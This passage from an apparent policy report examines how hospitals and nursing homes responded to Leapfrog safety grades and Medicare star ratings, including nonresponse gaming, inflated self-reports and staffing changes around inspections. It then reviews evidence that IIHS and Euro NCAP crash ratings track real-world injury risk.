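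Real scores varied more than that, but the pattern is the same as in the simulation. A perfect report raised a hospital's score a little, an imperfect one lowered it a lot, and not reporting avoided the loss because Leapfrog moved the weight to other measures. A hospital that knew of a gap in its practices could therefore close the gap, not report, or falsely claim to be perfect. Only closing the gap would have protected patients, and it was probably the most expensive choice.

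Survey answers alone could raise a grade only by a limited amount, though. The process measures in today's survey make up 35% of the grade. With the invented figures above, a hospital with full marks on all of them would score about 0.12 above the average hospital. That might turn a high B into an A, but it couldn't make up for terrible infection rates, because half the grade depends on outcomes.

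Leapfrog was already preparing a new formula when the study came out. By 2024 it counted three safe practices instead of eight, and they were worth 11% of the grade instead of nearly a quarter.

### The newer measures fill up

In 2020, Leapfrog also began reporting whether hospitals met a tougher standard for hand hygiene. The share that did rose from 11% that year to 78% by autumn 2024. Leapfrog reports similar increases for two measures of drug safety. The share of hospitals that met its standard for computer systems that catch prescribing errors rose from 65.6% in 2018 to 88.1%. For scanning barcodes at the bedside, so that each patient gets the right drug, the share rose from 47.3% to 86.9%.

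These figures are good evidence that hospitals respond to what Leapfrog measures, and a bedside barcode scanner is more than paperwork. If the grade helped bring in the scanners, it did some good. But hospitals are now nearing the maximum score on these measures as well. In spring 2025, the average hospital that answered the survey scored 362 out of 400 on the two drug measures, hand hygiene and intensive-care staffing combined.

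Leapfrog reports these gains alongside a fall in infections. Between the autumn 2022 and autumn 2024 grades, bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes into a large vein) fell by 38%, urinary infections from catheters by 36% and infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, by 34%. These falls look large partly because infection rates in the 2022 grades were the highest since 2016. Hospital ratings tend to use data that are one to two years old, so the 2022 grades probably reflect the worst of the pandemic. Infections might well have fallen from that peak without any change in hand hygiene. It would be more informative to check whether infections fell faster at the hospitals that newly met the standard than at those that did not.

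### Do A hospitals harm fewer patients?

Leapfrog tells the public that hospitals with better grades are safer. It cites an estimate by Johns Hopkins researchers that patients are twice as likely to die of a preventable problem at a hospital with a C, D or F as at one with an A. In 2019 it put the extra risk at D and F hospitals at 92%, according to Healthcare Dive.

Those differences are large, but some difference is expected because the grade already counts deaths. Outcomes make up half of the grade, and in 2013 they included deaths among surgical patients with treatable complications. A hospital where more of these patients die gets a lower grade, so low grades will be associated with more deaths even if the process half is worthless. To find out whether the grade gives patients any information beyond the death and injury figures, a researcher would need to compare grades with later harm,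 or with kinds of harm that the grade leaves out.

Leapfrog's safety grades match Medicare's star ratings only slightly more often than chance would produce. In *Hospital Rating Organizations' Quality and Patient Safety Scores*, Badr, Nahle and colleagues (2024) compared Leapfrog's letter grades for 2,384 hospitals with Medicare's ratings of one to five stars. The two ratings differed for 70% of hospitals, and by at least two steps for 25%. Eight hospitals had an A from Leapfrog and one star from Medicare. If the same numbers of letters and stars had been assigned at random, the ratings would have differed for about 76% of hospitals, and by at least two steps for about 35%.

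Medicare's stars cover more than safety, including readmissions and patients' experience, so the disagreement doesn't show that Leapfrog is wrong. The raters also disagree about plain facts, which is more surprising. Badr and colleagues looked for hospitals where surgeons had left an object such as a sponge inside a patient. They found 198 in Leapfrog's data and 444 in data from Healthgrades, a commercial rating company, but only 164 hospitals appeared in both. The raters may have used different periods or definitions, but patients have no way of knowing that.

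Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality*. Across 1,390 hospitals, patients gave higher ratings to hospitals with better safety grades. The average rating was 3.3 out of 5 at A hospitals, 2.8 at C hospitals and 1.6 at the seven F hospitals. However, these ratings measure patients' opinions rather than injuries, and they aren't independent of the grades, which already include some of what patients report about communication.

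### What is a blank answer worth?

In the 2012–2013 round, only about 1,100 of the 2,600 graded hospitals had answered the survey. For the rest, Leapfrog used whatever data it could get from other sources. Hwang and colleagues found that these hospitals could therefore score at most 65 out of 100 for their drug-ordering systems and 85 for their intensive-care staffing. These measures also counted for more, because Leapfrog had dropped the eight safe practices and spread their weight over the remaining measures. The weight of drug ordering rose from 6.1% to 11.0%, and that of intensive-care staffing from 7.0% to 12.6%.

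To test how much skipping the survey mattered, Hwang and colleagues took 17 highly ranked hospitals that had not answered it and gave them the average marks of 18 highly ranked hospitals that had. Fifteen scores rose, and eight hospitals rose by one or two letter grades. Baylor University Medical Center in Dallas, for example, went from a C to an A. But the exercise assumes that the hospitals that had not answered would have done as well as the others, which is the point in dispute. Before this change, the difference between the two groups' average scores was not statistically significant. One of the paper's four authors ran a medical center that had declined the survey.

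This result is compatible with what Smith and colleagues found, although the two look like opposites. A hospital that didn't report scored lower than it would have with a good report, but higher than it would have with an honest report of imperfect performance.

By 2023 Leapfrog was filling in most of the gaps more generously. It reused a hospital's last score if that was recent enough. Otherwise, for drug ordering, barcodes and hand hygiene, it gave the hospital the average score of similar hospitals. Statisticians routinely fill in missing values this way, which they call imputation. But in a rating, the rated party can see the rule and choose whether to answer, so any hospital that expected to score below the average did better by not answering.

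In theory, giving hospitals that don't answer the average score of those that do can lead more and more hospitals to stop answering. Suppose five hospitals would score 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The average is 80, so the two weakest stop answering and receive 80. The average of the remaining three is now 90, which gives the hospital with 80 a reason to stop too. In practice, participation didn't collapse but reached 64% in 2023, so hospitals must have had other reasons to take part, such as pressure from employers or peers. The rule still gave weak hospitals higher scores than they would have earned by answering, and Leapfrog wanted to end that.

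In autumn 2024, Leapfrog switched to giving hospitals with no score from the previous two rounds the score for its lowest category, "Limited Achievement", on all four survey measures in the table. These hospitals received 15 out of 100 for drug ordering, 25 for barcodes, 5 for intensive-care staffing and 15 for hand hygiene, a total of 60 out of 400. No hospital that answered the survey had been in the lowest category on all four measures.

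An average hospital could thus gain about 300 of the 400 points by answering the survey, before it changed anything on its wards. Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, estimated that this took two weeks of staff time. Patients and employers do learn something from the answers, but answering had become an easy way to earn points without making care safer. In spring 2025, no hospital that answered the survey received an F.

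The penalty seems to have persuaded more hospitals to participate. Participation rose from 64% in 2023 to 73%, and then to 79% after the change, though some of that rise may already have been under way. Leapfrog argued in court that more participation leads to safer care, but the judge found nothing in the record to support that claim.

### Five hospitals in Florida

The hospitals that sued are all in Palm Beach County and belong to Tenet Healthcare, a large hospital company. They stopped answering the survey during the pandemic. When they last took part, in 2021, they scored 370 out of 400 on the four measures. In spring 2024, three had a C and two had a D. From that autumn, none had a grade above D.

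On March 6, 2026, Judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled that Leapfrog's treatment of these hospitals was unfair and deceptive under Florida's consumer-protection law. He ordered Leapfrog to withdraw the grades, notify everyone who had paid to use them, and stop grading the five hospitals by this or any similar method.

The judge based the ruling of unfairness largely on Leapfrog's motives. Binder had written that giving the lowest score would be "a major incentive to report to the survey". A member of Leapfrog's own expert panel had called the plan a "backdoor approach to penalizing nonparticipation" and advised Leapfrog to impose any penalty openly. The judge also noted that Leapfrog sells its data, which are worth more when more hospitals take part.

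Leapfrog's public presentation of the grades was deceptive. Its website said that the grade reflects how well a hospital does on safety, not whether it completes the survey. A marketing professor testified that it took 23 clicks to reach the footnote explaining the assigned scores. About 3% of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened the document explaining the method. A misleading safety grade can itself put patients at risk. One man with an open finger fracture left a hospital against medical advice after his daughter looked up its grade, although the hospital had a dedicated hand-surgery unit.

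Leapfrog's best defence was that hospitals that skip its survey tend to be worse, which would make a low mark a reasonable guess. Leapfrog says its new rule reflects an analysis of how hospitals with missing data had performed. The district court heard no persuasive evidence at trial that hospitals that skipped the survey were worse, and it accepted that the survey's burden was reason enough for a busy hospital to skip it. Judge Middlebrooks objected only to the particular numbers Leapfrog had imputed, which its own programme manager had called "mathematically arbitrary", and not to imputation in general.

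The penalty's effect on the five grades is less certain than the ruling suggests. Leapfrog's expert removed the four measures, spread their weight over the rest, and found that the hospitals' grades stayed just as poor. The hospitals' expert gave them average marks on all seven missing process measures and reached a different conclusion. The judge thought neither expert had settled the matter, though he found several reasons to side with the hospitals. All five had received a C or a D under the older, more lenient rule, so they may have been mediocre hospitals with Fs that Leapfrog could not justify.

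### Is a grade an opinion?

Leapfrog publicly responded to the ruling on free-speech grounds. In *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder*, Binder (2026) argued that Americans have a right to hear her organisation's expert view of a hospital, and that the ruling puts every published rating at risk, "from Amazon to Experian to Moody’s to Yelp". She also objected to the judge treating hospitals as consumers of the grade. By that reasoning, she said in Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog ordered to remove safety grades for 5 Tenet hospitals*, a company could sue a credit-rating agency for downgrading it.

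The worry is serious because a rater that fears a lawsuit from everyone it marks down will mark fewer people down. *Leapfrog appeals judge's ruling for South Florida hospitals over safety grades* (Mayer, 2026) reports Leapfrog's argument that its grades are constitutionally protected opinions. That argument is hard to square with Leapfrog's statement to patients on its own website that "we know 'A' hospitals do a better job at preventing errors." This is a factual claim, and a patient who chooses a surgeon based on it will take it as one.

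The federal appeals court in Atlanta opened the case on May 1, 2026, and The Leapfrog Group (2026) filed its opening brief on September 10. In June, Judge Middlebrooks of the trial court rejected Leapfrog's challenge to his decision and refused, for the time being, to make Leapfrog pay the hospitals' $10.5 million in legal fees. WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* (2026) describes this ruling as the denial of an appeal, but it did not decide the case in Atlanta. In November, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, brought a separate suit against Leapfrog and Binder. Gay (2026), in *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades*, reports that he makes much the same complaint about hospitals that declined the survey.

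### Where the low grades went

The order covered five hospitals, but in spring 2026 Leapfrog withheld grades from all 450 hospitals nationwide that had answered neither of its last two surveys. Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group's latest safety grades have far fewer low scores* reports that the number of Ds dropped from 224 the previous autumn to 55 and the number of Fs from 22 to 5, while the number of As hardly changed.

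The obvious explanation for most of the drop over those six months is that Leapfrog had stopped grading the hospitals it used to penalise, although some American hospitals may have become safer. Changes in the share of good grades mean little unless both counts include the same hospitals.

Binder said in March that a new method would let Leapfrog grade every hospital again by autumn. Leapfrog still left 447 hospitals out of its November 18, 2026 grades. The others received 900 As, 774 Bs, 655 Cs, 35 Ds and 3 Fs.

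Because Leapfrog now withholds grades from hospitals that ignore its survey, a hospital that expects a D can avoid it by not responding. Leapfrog's website will instead show a red "Declined to Respond" notice, according to Twenter, but many patients will find that less alarming than a D. The number of ungraded hospitals has hardly changed so far, but a rise would take time to appear because a hospital that answered either of the last two surveys still gets a grade. If the number does rise, the last scores of the hospitals that stopped responding will show whether they were the weak ones.

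Every rule for scoring missing answers has this problem. If the rater fills them in generously, hospitals with poor results gain by not answering, while harsh scores let hospitals gain points just by answering, whatever their care is like. The fairest value would be the average score that the nonresponding hospitals would have earned, but someone has to find that out, for instance by inspecting a random sample of them. Even then, the worst of these hospitals would gain by not answering, though much less than they did when Leapfrog gave them the average score of hospitals that answered.

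Hwang and colleagues suggested in 2014 that Leapfrog could grade all hospitals only on measures it has for every one of them. That would remove the reward for answering the survey and the penalty for not answering, but it would also discard much of what the survey reveals about drug safety and staffing. Hwang and colleagues also asked Leapfrog to make it obvious which hospitals had taken part. A rater could do this by printing "did not answer" next to a grade based on public data alone, so that readers can judge what the missing answers mean. Graders of AI companies who rely on voluntary surveys face the same choice, with far less public data.

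## What happened when nursing homes could raise their own star ratings?

American nursing homes once supplied much of the information behind their own star ratings, as hospitals still do with the practices they report to Leapfrog. But government inspectors also visit the homes, so researchers can compare what a home reported with what the inspectors found.

The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) launched the ratings in December 2008, about a year after Senator Ron Wyden asked why it was "easier to shop for washing machines" than for a nursing home.

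### From three stars to five

A home's rating starts with its inspection. State inspectors visit unannounced on behalf of CMS about once a year and stay for several days. They give points for each fault, from 4 for an isolated problem that could have harmed someone to 150 or more for widespread and immediate danger. CMS gives five stars to the 10% of homes in each state with the fewest points and one star to the 20% with the most, and divides the rest equally among two, three and four stars.

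CMS's *Design for Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2009) sets out how the overall rating then moved up or down:

- A home gained a star if it had four or five stars for staffing and this was more than its inspection rating. It lost a star if it had only one for staffing.
- It gained another star if it had five stars for "quality measures", such as how many residents had pressure sores or were in pain. It lost a star if it had only one.
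- A home with one star from its inspectors could gain only one more.

Both adjustments relied on information the home reported about itself. The home filled in a form giving its staffing for the two weeks before the inspection, and its own staff assessed the residents.

A hypothetical home has three stars from its inspectors and 100 residents with average needs. On a normal day its staff provide 330 hours of nursing care, 30 of them by registered nurses. That is 3.30 hours per resident, which earns three stars for staffing and leaves the overall rating at three. If the home adds one eight-hour nurse aide shift each day for the two weeks before the inspection, it can report 3.38 hours. That is above the 3.376 threshold for four staffing stars, and it raises the overall rating to four. If the home's own assessments also put its quality measures at the level that only the top 10% of homes reached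 when the rating began, its overall rating rises to five.

CMS said it rewarded four staffing stars as well as five because four were hard to earn. It said a home had to reach at least one of two staffing levels from its research, either 0.55 hours of registered nursing or 4.08 hours of total care per resident. But its scoring table also gave four stars to homes just above the median on both measures, like the home in this example.

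### Better care or better reports?

Ratings rose quickly. Brookings' *Misleading scores detected in the federal nursing home rating system* reports that the share of homes with five stars overall grew from 11% in 2009 to 25% in 2013, while the share with one star fell from 22% to 10%. The share with five stars for quality measures grew from 11% to 33%.

Inspection ratings did not rise overall in the same years, because CMS resets the thresholds every month to keep the same share of homes at each level. They would not have risen even if every home had become twice as safe, so they don't show whether care improved.

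In *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016) looked for better ways to tell inflated reports from real improvement. They combined the ratings of 1,219 Californian homes from 2009 to 2013 with state records of profits and complaints. In 125 cases, a home's own reports had lifted it from three stars to five.

Those reports agreed only weakly with what inspectors found, which raises doubts about their accuracy. The correlation between inspection stars and self-reported stars in the same year was about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The correlation between self-reported stars and the next year's inspection was −0.094, so homes that reported better care did not later get better inspections. This doesn't prove that the reports were false, because inspectors also look at kitchens, medicines and residents' rights, and a home could hire more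 nurses without doing better overall. The inspection rating also combined three years of visits, so a recent improvement would have shown up slowly.

Complaints from residents and families offered another test. The table gives the average number per home.

| Stars from inspectors | Homes whose overall rating stayed the same | Homes lifted to five stars |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Four | 3.5 | 2.8 |
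| Five | 2.4 | Already at five |

Some homes had five stars overall but only three from inspectors. They drew about 70% more complaints than homes with five stars overall and five from inspectors. CMS's website also showed the inspection rating, but a family that looked only at the overall stars would have missed the difference. Among homes that inspectors gave three stars, Han and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in complaints between those that gained stars and those that did not. But homes that rose from four inspection stars to five overall had fewer complaints than other homes with four inspection stars. That difference was significant on one of two tests, so some of the extra stars may have reflected better care.

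The complaints test is also not fully independent, because CMS counts confirmed complaints in the inspection score. Inspection stars were therefore bound to match complaints better than the self-reported stars did.

### The value of two more stars

Homes had a financial reason to want a higher rating. Han and colleagues calculated that three-star homes made an average profit of $10.44 per resident per day, and five-star homes made $16.88. For a full home of 87 residents, the average size in the study, that difference comes to about $200,000 a year. The stars may not have caused all of the difference, since better homes may also attract residents who pay more.

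The researchers also found that homes with more to gain were more likely to gain stars from their own reports. However, they measured the possible gain from the inspection rating alone, which also determines how far a home can rise. A three-star home has the most to gain and can rise two stars, while a five-star home has nothing to gain and can't rise. Homes with more to gain would therefore be somewhat more likely to add stars even if every home told the truth.

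### Six per cent of what?

To estimate rating inflation, Han and colleagues picked out 1,345 yearly records that looked honest. In these, the home's reports had not raised its overall rating, and it had fewer complaints than the median for homes with similar self-reported scores. They used these records to estimate how ratings normally varied with features such as size and ownership. They then predicted the highest plausible rating for each of the other 3,033 records and flagged the 184 (6.07%) whose actual rating was higher. When they used a lower cutoff for a plausible rating, they flagged 379 (12.5%).

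NIHCM's *Do Nursing Homes Inflate Their Medicare Star Ratings* summarises the result as at least 6% of homes inflating their ratings, but the figure is 6% of the suspect records, or about 4% of all records.

The figure is a lower bound because the method detects only extreme cases. It misses homes that exaggerated but stayed within the plausible range. It also misses many homes that exaggerated to avoid losing a star, because their overall rating did not go up, and it would count those with few complaints as honest.

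The method could also have flagged homes that had reported honestly. None of the homes in the "honest" records had gained a star, so the model had no examples of homes that had earned one fairly. The estimate is therefore a minimum only if the model is roughly right about honest homes' ratings.

Hospital records provide more direct evidence of misreporting. In *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, Sanghavi and Chen (2023) identified 98,669 falls between 2011 and 2017 that sent nursing home residents to hospital with major injuries. The homes had reported only 60% of these falls to CMS, and 67.7% of the serious pressure ulcers that put residents in hospital.

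Nursing homes that reported a smaller share of their serious falls looked safer. Sanghavi and Chen compared homes that reported less than half of these falls with homes that reported at least 80%. The two groups sent residents to hospital after falls at nearly the same rate, 1.2 and 1.3 per 100 residents. But the homes that reported less had a better published score for falls and slightly more stars for quality measures (3.69 against 3.52), though fewer stars for inspections and staffing.

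Sanghavi and Chen found that about 70% of homes reported fewer than 80% of their serious falls, so under-reporting went far beyond the few homes that Han and colleagues flagged. Sanghavi and Chen's figures can't show whether homes left falls out to raise their ratings or because they kept careless records.

### What the payroll records showed

In April 2018, CMS switched from the two-week staffing form to daily payroll records. CMS warned in *Transition to Payroll-Based Journal (PBJ) Data* (2018) that a home would get one star for staffing if it sent no data by the deadline or if an audit found large errors.

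KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’* compared the new figures with the old ones for more than 14,000 homes. Seven in ten had lower staffing under the new method, with an average decrease of 12%. CMS discouraged the comparison because the two methods covered different periods and counted hours differently. A nursing-home trade group likened it to comparing Fahrenheit with Celsius. David Grabowski, a health-policy professor at Harvard, thought the comparison was fair because CMS used both sets of figures for the same purpose.

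Many of these homes kept their stars because CMS still graded staffing largely by comparing homes with one another, and rankings change little when most homes' figures fall together. The homes that most clearly lost stars were those that lacked registered nurses on too many days or couldn't prove they had them. In July 2018, CMS gave 1,387 of 15,616 homes, about 9%, one star for staffing, according to KFF Health News. Ratings fell more widely when CMS changed its scoring rules in April 2019. Kramer (2019), in *Why is CMS emphasizing staffing more in the Five-Star ratings*, calculated that the average home lost 0.3 stars for total nursing staff and 0.5 for registered nurses.

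It is harder to tell whether the switch led homes to hire more staff or take better care of residents. Every home switched at the same time, so there is no comparison group, and reliable daily records go back only a year or two before the switch.

The records revealed staffing shortfalls on particular days that accurate quarterly averages had hidden. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) found that staffing was about 17% lower at weekends in 2017 and 2018, and registered-nurse staffing was 38% lower. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found that 7% of homes fell below a federal staffing requirement on at least 30 days in 2018.

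Beechtree, a nursing home in Ithaca, New York, had four stars for staffing, and its payroll records roughly matched the staffing it had previously reported. Its staffing ranged from one aide for every eight residents on its best days to one for every 18 on its worst. Jay Vandemark, who lived there after a stroke, told KFF Health News that "it's almost like a ghost town" on weekends.

### While the inspectors are there

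Inspections are harder to fake than a form, but homes can prepare for them. Each inspection must take place within 15 months of the last, which critics cited in *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores* say makes them predictable. The exact date is less predictable. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that the gap between inspections averaged 390 days, with a standard deviation of 70.

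Chen and Dillender used daily payroll data from over 15,000 homes to study how homes changed around inspections between 2017 and 2019. They compared each home with itself on similar days further from the inspection. The changes were largest on the day before the inspection ended, when nurses worked 8.0% more hours than usual and nurse aides 3.4% more. New admissions fell by as much as 9%. Homes also discharged, mostly to hospitals, up to 4% more of the patients who would return within two weeks, leaving staff fewer residents to look after.

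Staffing returned to normal, or slightly below it, the day after the inspectors left. Vaccination rates also rose around inspections, and that increase lasted longer because residents stay vaccinated.

These changes don't prove that homes knew the date in advance. CMS has no reliable record of when inspections began, so Chen and Dillender can't cleanly separate preparation from a reaction to the inspectors' arrival. Discharges and vaccinations peaked earlier than staffing, which suggests that some homes had warning. Either way, inspectors who arrive unannounced may not see an ordinary day, which also matters for proposals to make surprise checks of AI companies.

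The extra shifts also seem too small to explain the whole 12% gap between the old staffing reports and the payroll records. Nurses and aides together worked only about 5% more hours even on the busiest day, and the old form covered two weeks. Homes may have added more staff before 2018, when those two weeks also determined their staffing stars. The rest of the gap must come from the different counting rules or inaccurate reports, but nobody has established how much comes from each.

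The inspection ratings still carried useful information. Because people tend to choose a nearby home, Chen and Dillender compared patients who lived closer to a home with an above-median inspection rating against patients who lived closer to a below-median one. The two groups had similar predicted risks of dying. Going to a better-rated home because it was closer reduced the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. The reduction was larger among homes that added fewer staff during inspections.

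This makes sense if most homes improve their care by a similar amount for inspections. Inspectors then see better care than usual nearly everywhere, but the better homes still tend to get higher ratings. The ratings can therefore help a family choose between two homes, even though they are poor evidence that either one meets a fixed standard on an ordinary Sunday. However, inspection ratings explained only about 10% of the variation in how homes affected patients' survival.

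### Some homes did improve

Publishing results also led some homes to improve their care. *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality* summarises earlier studies of CMS's public website. Those studies found that homes used fewer physical restraints and antipsychotic drugs, and that residents had less pain and walked better, largely because of steps the homes took. The website published individual measures for years before it had stars, so the stars may not have caused all of the improvement.

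Many of these measures also came from the homes' own assessments. A fall in reported pain could mean that residents were more comfortable or that staff recorded less pain. The antipsychotic measure has a similar weakness because it leaves out residents with schizophrenia, for whom these drugs are a standard treatment. A home can therefore improve its score by prescribing less or by recording more schizophrenia. CMS began auditing these diagnoses in 2023. A home with inaccurate records drops to one star for quality measures for six months, which also lowers its overall rating by one star.

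The US Department of Veterans Affairs began publishing ratings of its 134 nursing homes in 2018. *Quality Improvement Efforts in VA Community Living Centers Increased Following Public Reporting* (Davila, Mills and colleagues, 2021) found that the homes put more effort into improving care afterwards, although more effort does not always mean better results for residents.

Managers may also need to believe a rating before they act on it. In a 2004 survey of 724 administrators, 80% had looked at their home's first public report card, but their response depended on whether they thought the scores were valid. Inflated scores may therefore give honest managers a reason to ignore the rating, in addition to misleading families.

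### How the stars work in 2026

The overall rating still starts with the inspection, which CMS still grades on a curve within each state, according to its *Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2026). In August 2026, a home with 60 fault points would have had five stars for inspections in New Mexico and one in Kentucky. CMS grades this way because some states' inspectors are stricter than others, but the curve also hides any real difference in care between states.

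CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) lists six staffing measures that now come from payroll records: total nursing hours, registered-nurse hours, weekend hours, and the turnover of nursing staff, registered nurses and administrators. Since July 2022, staffing has added a star to a home's overall rating only if the home has five stars for staffing. The home in the earlier example, with three stars for its inspection, four for staffing and five for quality measures, would now get four stars overall instead of five. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* (April 2026) argues that the turnover measures miss a growing number of short-term workers.

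The quality measures still depend partly on self-reports, though CMS has been adding data that homes can't easily control. It has used some hospital and insurance claims since 2016. It added claims data to the antipsychotic measure in January 2026, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Posts Updates to the Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System*. CMS also raises the thresholds for the quality-measure stars by half of the average improvement in scores, most recently in July 2026. If the average home gains 20 points, the thresholds rise by 10, so homes keep some benefit from improving but can't all reach five stars as easily as before.

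Five stars now bring a further reward. CMS (2026) announced in July that highly rated homes would qualify for a lighter inspection, with about 12% of homes qualifying at first. In these inspections, fewer inspectors look at fewer residents in roughly half the usual time (PALTmed, *CMS launch nursing home risk based survey nationwide September 8 2026*, 2026). CMS wants to free up inspectors for more dangerous homes because Congress has not increased the annual inspection budget since 2015. Some states badly need the help. In Alabama, 84% of homes had gone at least two years without a standard inspection, according to June 2026 figures in *Nursing Home Inspect* (Talbot, Groeger and Ornstein, 2017).

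A home needs five stars overall to qualify for a shorter inspection, but its inspection score only has to be in the better half for its state. That includes some homes with three inspection stars, which can reach five overall with top marks for staffing and quality measures. A home's own assessments of its residents can therefore still help it earn a shorter visit from the inspectors who might find mistakes in them. CMS does exclude homes with recent citations for harming residents, and states can still do a full inspection if, for example, someone complains.

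## Do car crash ratings show that a higher tier can mean lower risk?

Nursing homes could raise their own stars by filling in a form, but carmakers have much less chance to raise theirs because the organisations that rate cars crash them and measure the damage. Real crashes are also common enough for researchers to compare the ratings with deaths and injuries. These comparisons are the best evidence that a higher tier can mean lower risk, although some carmakers have protected mainly the seats that the tests covered.

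Two organisations supply most of this evidence. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American non-profit funded by car insurers. It began rating cars in 1995. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) is a group of transport ministries, motoring clubs, insurers and research institutes that has tested cars since 1997.

### How a wrecked car gets its rating

IIHS rates a car separately on each test, as Good, Acceptable, Marginal or Poor. In its oldest test, the moderate overlap test, 40% of the car's width hits a crumpling barrier at 40 mph. In the small overlap test, which began in 2012, only 25% of the width hits a rigid barrier, much as when the corner of a car hits a tree. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains that this kind of impact often misses the main beam at the front of the car, so the passenger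 compartment has to absorb more of the energy.

Engineers base the small overlap rating on how far the wreckage pushes into the passenger compartment, what the sensors in a crash-test dummy record, and how well the belts and airbags control the dummy's movement. IIHS also runs a side test, in which a barrier that imitates an SUV or pickup strikes the car. From 2009 to 2022 it tested roofs too, and to earn a Good rating, a roof had to withstand at least four times the car's weight before it caved in by 5 inches.

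Euro NCAP combines its tests into an overall rating of up to five stars. Bäumer, Hautzinger and Pfeiffer report in *Method Development Study on Generating a Safety Performance Indicator* that each rating uses up about seven cars. Under Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), a car earns up to 100 points each for safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and safety after a crash. Five stars require 80% in every area, four stars 70%, and so on down to 40% for one star. The thresholds are lower for crash avoidance in 2026 and for safe driving in 2026 and 2027. Among the first three areas, a surplus of up to 5 points can make up a shortfall in a neighbouring area.

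Suppose a car scores 95% in the first three areas and 62% for safety after a crash. Its average is 91.7% using the weights Euro NCAP applies when it picks the best car in each class. It still gets only three stars, because its weakest area sets the limit. A rating that added up the points, as LEED long did, could put it in the top tier.

Other rules limit how far a car can make up for poor protection with points earned elsewhere. A car that qualifies for five stars drops to four if any part of a dummy's body is rated red, the worst colour. In frontal tests, a car earns points for automatically avoiding pedestrians and cyclists only if it also scores at least 10 out of 20 for protecting the people it hits.

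### Do drivers of five-star cars survive more crashes?

For Germany's highway research institute, Bäumer and colleagues reviewed studies of Euro NCAP's star ratings. The largest study, by Kullgren and colleagues in 2019, covered 102,466 two-car collisions in Sweden from 1994 to 2018. It compared the risk to the driver of a rated car with the risk to the driver of the other car. In the table, 1 means both drivers faced the same risk.

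| Stars for protecting adults in the car | Any injury | Serious or fatal injury | Fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Three | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Four | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Five | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Drivers of five-star cars were about 40% less likely to die than drivers of two-star cars, and 22% less likely to suffer a serious or fatal injury. But four-star cars were no better than three-star cars at preventing deaths. These stars rate only how well a car protects the adults inside it, so the study does not validate the overall rating.

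The Swedish researchers adjusted for the year of the crash and the difference in mass between the two cars. Bäumer and colleagues still criticise the method because two-star and five-star cars collided with different kinds of car, so their comparison groups differ. The analysis also did not fully account for the pairing of drivers, which may have made the stars look less useful than they are.

Mass can greatly affect the results. In German crashes from 1998 to 2002, an index of how often drivers were killed or badly hurt was 28% lower for four-star cars than for two-star cars. After the researchers adjusted for mass, the gap shrank to 17%. Their model also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age and sex. Three-star cars did not differ significantly from two-star cars.

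Star ratings seem to predict the risk of severe injuries better than that of minor ones. Lie and Tingvall (2002) found that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in severe crashes than cars with two stars or no rating, but found no significant difference for minor injuries. They also warned that the link might be weaker for individual models, which are what buyers want to know about.

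IIHS researchers have done similar studies of the institute's own ratings. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, controlled for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. The table shows their results alongside those of a 2011 study of side crashes by Teoh and Lund.

| Rating | Reduction in risk of death in side crashes, compared with Poor | Reduction in risk of death in frontal crashes, compared with Poor |
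|---|---|---|
| Good | 70% | 12% |
| Acceptable | 64% | 11% |
| Marginal | 49% | 5% (not statistically significant) |

In both studies, cars in higher tiers had lower risk, but risk differed little between the top two. A buyer reduces risk much more by avoiding a car rated Poor for side crashes than by choosing one rated Good over one rated Acceptable.

The frontal figures probably understate how much a Good small overlap rating reduces deaths in the crashes the test imitates. American crash records don't identify those crashes, so Teoh and Monfort had to include every frontal crash. An earlier IIHS study found that small overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars rated Good for moderate overlap. Nobody has the data to check this, but if small overlap crashes cause a quarter of the deaths and account for the whole benefit,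 a 12% reduction overall would mean that a Good rating prevents about half of the deaths in those crashes.

### Did the ratings save 48,352 lives?

Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that carmakers' responses to five IIHS tests saved 48,352 lives in the United States from 1999 to 2024. For each test they calculated how much lower the death rate was in Good cars than in the rest, which they call effectiveness, *E*. If *D* people died in a year, and the share of rated cars with a Good rating had risen from *G*₀ to *G*, then

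lives saved = *D* × *E* × (*G* − *G*₀) / (1 − *E* × *G*).

Suppose that 1,000 people died, that Good cars halve the risk, and that their share rose from 10% to 90%. The formula gives 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.55, or about 727 lives saved.

This assumes that without IIHS the share of Good cars would have stayed at 10%. Government rules and the government's own crash ratings also pushed carmakers to improve. To limit this problem, the researchers left out cars without front airbags and, from the 2008 model year, cars without side airbags and electronic stability control. They argue that the timing of the tests supports crediting IIHS. However, all three researchers work for IIHS, and some of the improvement would surely have happened anyway.

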